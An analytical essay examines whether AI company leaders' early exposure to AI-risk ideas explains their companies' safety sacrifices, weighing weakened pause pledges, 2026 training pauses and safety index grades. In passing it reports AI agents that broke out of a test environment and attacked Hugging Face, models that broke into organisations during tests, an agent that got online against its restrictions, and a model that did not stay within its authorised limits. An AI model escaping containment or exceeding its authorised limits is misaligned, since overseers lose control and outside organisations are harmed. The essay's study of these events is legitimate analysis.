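It is hard to predict how a leader's early concern about AI risk will affect a company. A worried leader might hold back a dangerous model or rush out a competitive one to keep the company at the front, and could justify either by the same fear. Bernile and colleagues faced a similar problem with disasters, which make some people bold and others cautious, but they could use death tolls to predict which. There is no comparable measure of how strongly a book or a meeting affected someone. A fair test has to specify beforehand what counts as a sign of concern. Speed is a poor sign because concern could make a company move faster or slower. A better sign is how much staff, computing power and money a company gives up for safety, and how long it delays releases, since a founder who only wanted to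 win would have much less reason to make these sacrifices.

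## Whether those early views lasted in the companies' safety decisions

If early contact with AI-risk communities had a lasting effect on leaders, it should affect what their companies give up for safety. A leader who took the danger seriously in 2013 should still accept losses because of it in 2026, when delaying a model means lost sales and a smaller lead. Companies run by such leaders should also give up more for safety than companies whose leaders never shared the concern. Promises are weak evidence of this, because a company gives up nothing until it has to keep them.

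Six companies allow a rough comparison. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have leaders with early contact, and Meta, Mistral and xAI are the comparison group. xAI's placement is debatable because Musk warned about AI and gave money to the cause years before he founded the company.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI broke the team up. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised share.

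Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have needed to set aside much less than 20% of its later computing power. If a company has 100 units of computing power in 2023 and 1,000 units four years later, 20% of the original amount is only 2% of the later total.

Altman ran OpenAI throughout, except for five days in November 2023, when the board dismissed him and then reinstated him. His early reading and essays were the same when the company made the pledge as when it abandoned it. Because a chief executive's past does not change, it cannot by itself explain why the company's priorities changed.

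### Promises to pause

Four of the six companies had promised, in some form, to stop if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. All four had weakened the promise by April 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of AI companies' safety practices.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever safety measures fall behind (2023) | Delay only while it believes it has a significant lead (February 2026) |
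| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards (2023) | Halt at the most dangerous level, but possibly adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Put further release or development on hold (2024) | No commitment to pause (April 2026) |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical risk level, and do not release at the high level | Develop or release "with mitigations" (April 2026) |

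All four companies retreated from their promises, including the one whose leaders had no early contact, so early contact made no visible difference here. Google DeepMind's Legg was involved earlier than any other leader, and his company's promise was the only one to disappear completely.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the risk of catastrophe depends on several developers, so one company that holds back alone could make things worse. Its founders had given the same argument for starting the company, so they may have still held that belief when they dropped the promise. If so, the belief is a poor guide to what the company will do under pressure. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's 2023 wording would have expected it to stop when its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did.

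xAI still has a promise to shut down a dangerous system, which it published in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breach of its risk limits to a decision about releasing a model, so the promise may have survived because it never constrained anyone. Mistral has not published a safety framework.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies did accept some costs in 2026. The table lists the main cases and what came before each one.

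| When | Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its AI agents attacked another company in July |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| September | Meta | A model in its Muse series | Safety and security concerns |
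| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet |
| Autumn | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of the model |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

The July attack began as a security test. A large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI then paused some training and moved resources towards safety. Anthropic's pause was also temporary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

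OpenAI paused training in late September for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. One of its agents, which was supposed to be training without internet access, had got online and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI resumed training in October with internet access blocked. It had also used its own AI agents to look for weak points in the training systems, and they found some in almost every service they checked, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

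The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Withholding a finished model is a sacrifice, because OpenAI had already paid to develop it.

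Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model from November to January is the best candidate for one that came from long-held belief. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend), and that no incident had prompted it.

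Six weeks is a long delay in this industry. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it. The research group METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, it makes about as much progress on those tasks in six weeks as it made in twelve weeks the year before.

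Despite the delay, Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same month. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite the sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

Earlier incidents still had an influence in November, even though none occurred that month. Two months before, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as it was helping to build its own successors. His other reason was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about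 the dangers. By his own account, then, events of the previous few months had changed his mind about slowing down.

This fits the finding that recent experience affects people's choices more than distant experience does. An early imprint could still affect how a leader interprets an incident. Someone who spent an afternoon in 2013 arguing about machines that pursue the wrong goal might take the Hugging Face attack as a warning, while someone else might see a badly configured test. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how leaders with different pasts respond to the same event under similar conditions. The July attack does not allow this comparison, because OpenAI caused it and had more reason than its rivals to act.

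### How other leaders answered the call to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments try to reach a similar agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

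Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, but thezvi writes that neither company has given them all the access it promised, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets. Hassabis had said earlier in the year that he would support a pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute adds that all such offers from the leading companies depended on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms.

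Zuckerberg was less receptive. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's own delay of a Muse model. Mistral's leaders continue to play down the risk and sometimes dismiss it, according to the Future of Life Institute.

These leaders' public views have been fairly stable. Musk and Altman warned about AI in 2014 and 2015 and welcomed a slowdown in 2026. Zuckerberg and Mensch were sceptical of such warnings years ago, and their companies' positions still reflect that. The leaders' opinions therefore fit a lasting influence better than their companies' decisions do. Musk supports slowing down, but the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Zuckerberg doesn't think the industry needs to slow down, but his company delayed a model.

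### What outsiders can measure

For the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. The Future of Life Institute converts the grades into points, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. The scores below are from July 2026, before most of the pauses.

| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Answered the institute's survey |
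|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

The three companies in the early-contact group have the three highest scores. They also did better than the other three in each of the six areas, but these results are not independent, since a company that publishes detailed reports will do well in several areas.

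The safety ranking can change within months, although executives' formative experiences stay the same. xAI fell from fourth to seventh among the graded companies between the winter and summer editions, with Musk in charge throughout. Hardin (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* that Google DeepMind had dropped below OpenAI in an earlier edition. The gap between the leading three companies and the rest has lasted longer, and Cumming (2025) described it as widening in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

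The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The experts used public documents, press reports and a survey that four of the nine companies in the full index did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that does careful work in private would get a low score.

The index also comes from the communities whose influence is being examined, since Tallinn helped to found the institute and Musk funded it. The institute's staff chose to grade "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people. Leaders who spent years among people with the same concern would know what such a plan should contain, so their companies might score well without spending more on safety. Deliberate favouritism is unlikely, since the institute's experts gave a failing grade to the company that Musk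 runs.

Money, staff and computing power would be better measures of sacrifice, but companies reveal little about them. The institute's comparison of safety teams names the teams at OpenAI and Meta but gives a headcount only for the Chinese company Z.ai, which has more than ten technical staff in its safety centre. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, and that computing power was one of the main gaps in disclosure.

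The figures companies publish are hard to interpret without totals. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects. One hundred people would be a fifth of a 500-person group but a twentieth of a 2,000-person group. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to an independent fund for alignment research in February 2026, a quarter of what Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI in 2017. The charitable foundation connected to OpenAI has promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year, partly on resilience to AI, but has not said how much will go to making OpenAI's own models safer.

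### Three companies out of six

If a leader's past had no effect on safety and the six companies' ranks were random, a perfect split would still occur 5% of the time, because only one of the 20 ways to choose three companies from six picks out the top three. A perfect split is the strongest result possible with three companies in each group.

The evidence is weaker than that because the result depends on who counts as having had early contact. The table shows how the result changes with the grouping. The last column gives the chance that a random group of the same size would have a rank total at least as low.

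| Companies counted as having early-contact leaders | Ranks among the six | Chance of a result at least this good |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 1, 2, 3 | 1 in 20 (5%) |
| Those three and xAI | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2 in 15 (13%) |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind only | 1, 3 | 2 in 15 (13%) |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI | 1, 3, 5 | 7 in 20 (35%) |

The first grouping gives the best result, but it is hard to defend because it includes the man who read about the problem and leaves out the man who paid for research on it. Anyone who chose it after seeing the scores would be fitting the theory to the data.

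The full index also has three Chinese companies, which all scored below the top three. Including them would reduce the chance of a perfect split to 1 in 84. But they work under different laws and answer to a different government, so adding them would mostly add another reason for the scores to differ.

Even a real split would not show that early contact caused it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make some of the most capable models, so they have dangerous abilities to test for and more money for testing. Mistral is a much smaller company. With only six cases, researchers cannot adjust for size, country and technical progress as they do in studies of thousands of chief executives.

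### Other reasons to hold back

Competition explains the weakened promises better than early belief does. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote conditions about their rivals into their policies, and Meta, whose leader had never shared the fear, loosened its policy too. Competition could also explain some of the restraint. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed that every company slow down. An agreement holding them all to the same pace would protect its lead. Under its February policy, Anthropic would delay only while it was ahead, so the November delay would reveal more about its priorities if the company had been behind.

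Recent incidents explain the timing of the August and September pauses, especially since OpenAI paused after each of its own failures. They don't explain as well why Anthropic delayed its next model in November while continuing to release others.

Staff also pushed for a slower pace. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and several co-founders, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. Companies may listen to employees they cannot easily replace, but the Superalignment team was still shut down in 2024 after its leaders left.

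Staff pressure is difficult to separate from the founders' own views because the founders chose the staff. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to say so to the companies they turned down. If a founder's early beliefs attract employees who later hold the company to them, those beliefs could last even if the founder's own commitment weakened. This resembles how organisations can keep features from their founding, but it is a different claim from one about an executive's personal experience.

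Regulation gives companies another motive. In the November essay, Amodei set out principles for a federal law and described steps Anthropic was already taking to follow them. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") notes that Democrats were about to take control of Congress in January 2027. A company that already meets the standards it recommends would have an advantage over its rivals if those standards became law. But regulation does not easily explain why leaders would make large sacrifices. As legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, companies published fuller safety documents but weakened their promises to pause.

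It is unclear whether investors oppose such delays. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and announced the delay 11 days later. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, while the Bulgarian article gives a rise of 5%, perhaps from earlier in the day. Both figures suggest that shareholders did not think the delay very costly, though the price also reflects all the other news that day. Shareholders may also want caution, since a serious incident soon after the sale could cost them far more than a six-week delay.

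UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI could become, hours after Amodei's essay appeared. The timing makes it hard to treat the two companies as independent evidence. Their leaders watch each other, hire from each other and face the same critics, so one company's restraint may be a response to the other's.

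### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An unplanned change of leader would help most in answering this question. If Amodei or Hassabis left because of illness, researchers could compare the company's safety spending before and after, as they have done with debt after a chief executive's sudden departure. Researchers would learn little if the successor held similar views. But if the successor had no early contact with such views, and safety spending fell sharply while rivals' spending stayed the same, that would be much better evidence than anything available now.

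Researchers would also need dated internal budgets. A company could record each quarter what share of its computing power, technical staff and money went to safety, defined the same way each time. Recent incidents could not be the main explanation if the share was already high before July 2026 and changed little afterwards, but they probably were if it jumped in August. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could collect such figures, since METR has already examined internal data there.

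Making predictions in advance would prevent people from interpreting every decision as a sign of concern. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. A rival might release a clearly stronger model before then, while Anthropic's own tests still fall short. In that case, Anthropic would be expected to extend the delay if safety is a lasting priority, and to start training if competition explains its decisions. Researchers could write down both predictions now, along with what they would count as falling short.

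One correct prediction would prove little. If each decision were a coin toss, guessing would get five in a row right 1 time in 32. Five costly decisions at one company are not fully independent, but five correct predictions published in advance would be harder to dismiss than an explanation written afterwards.
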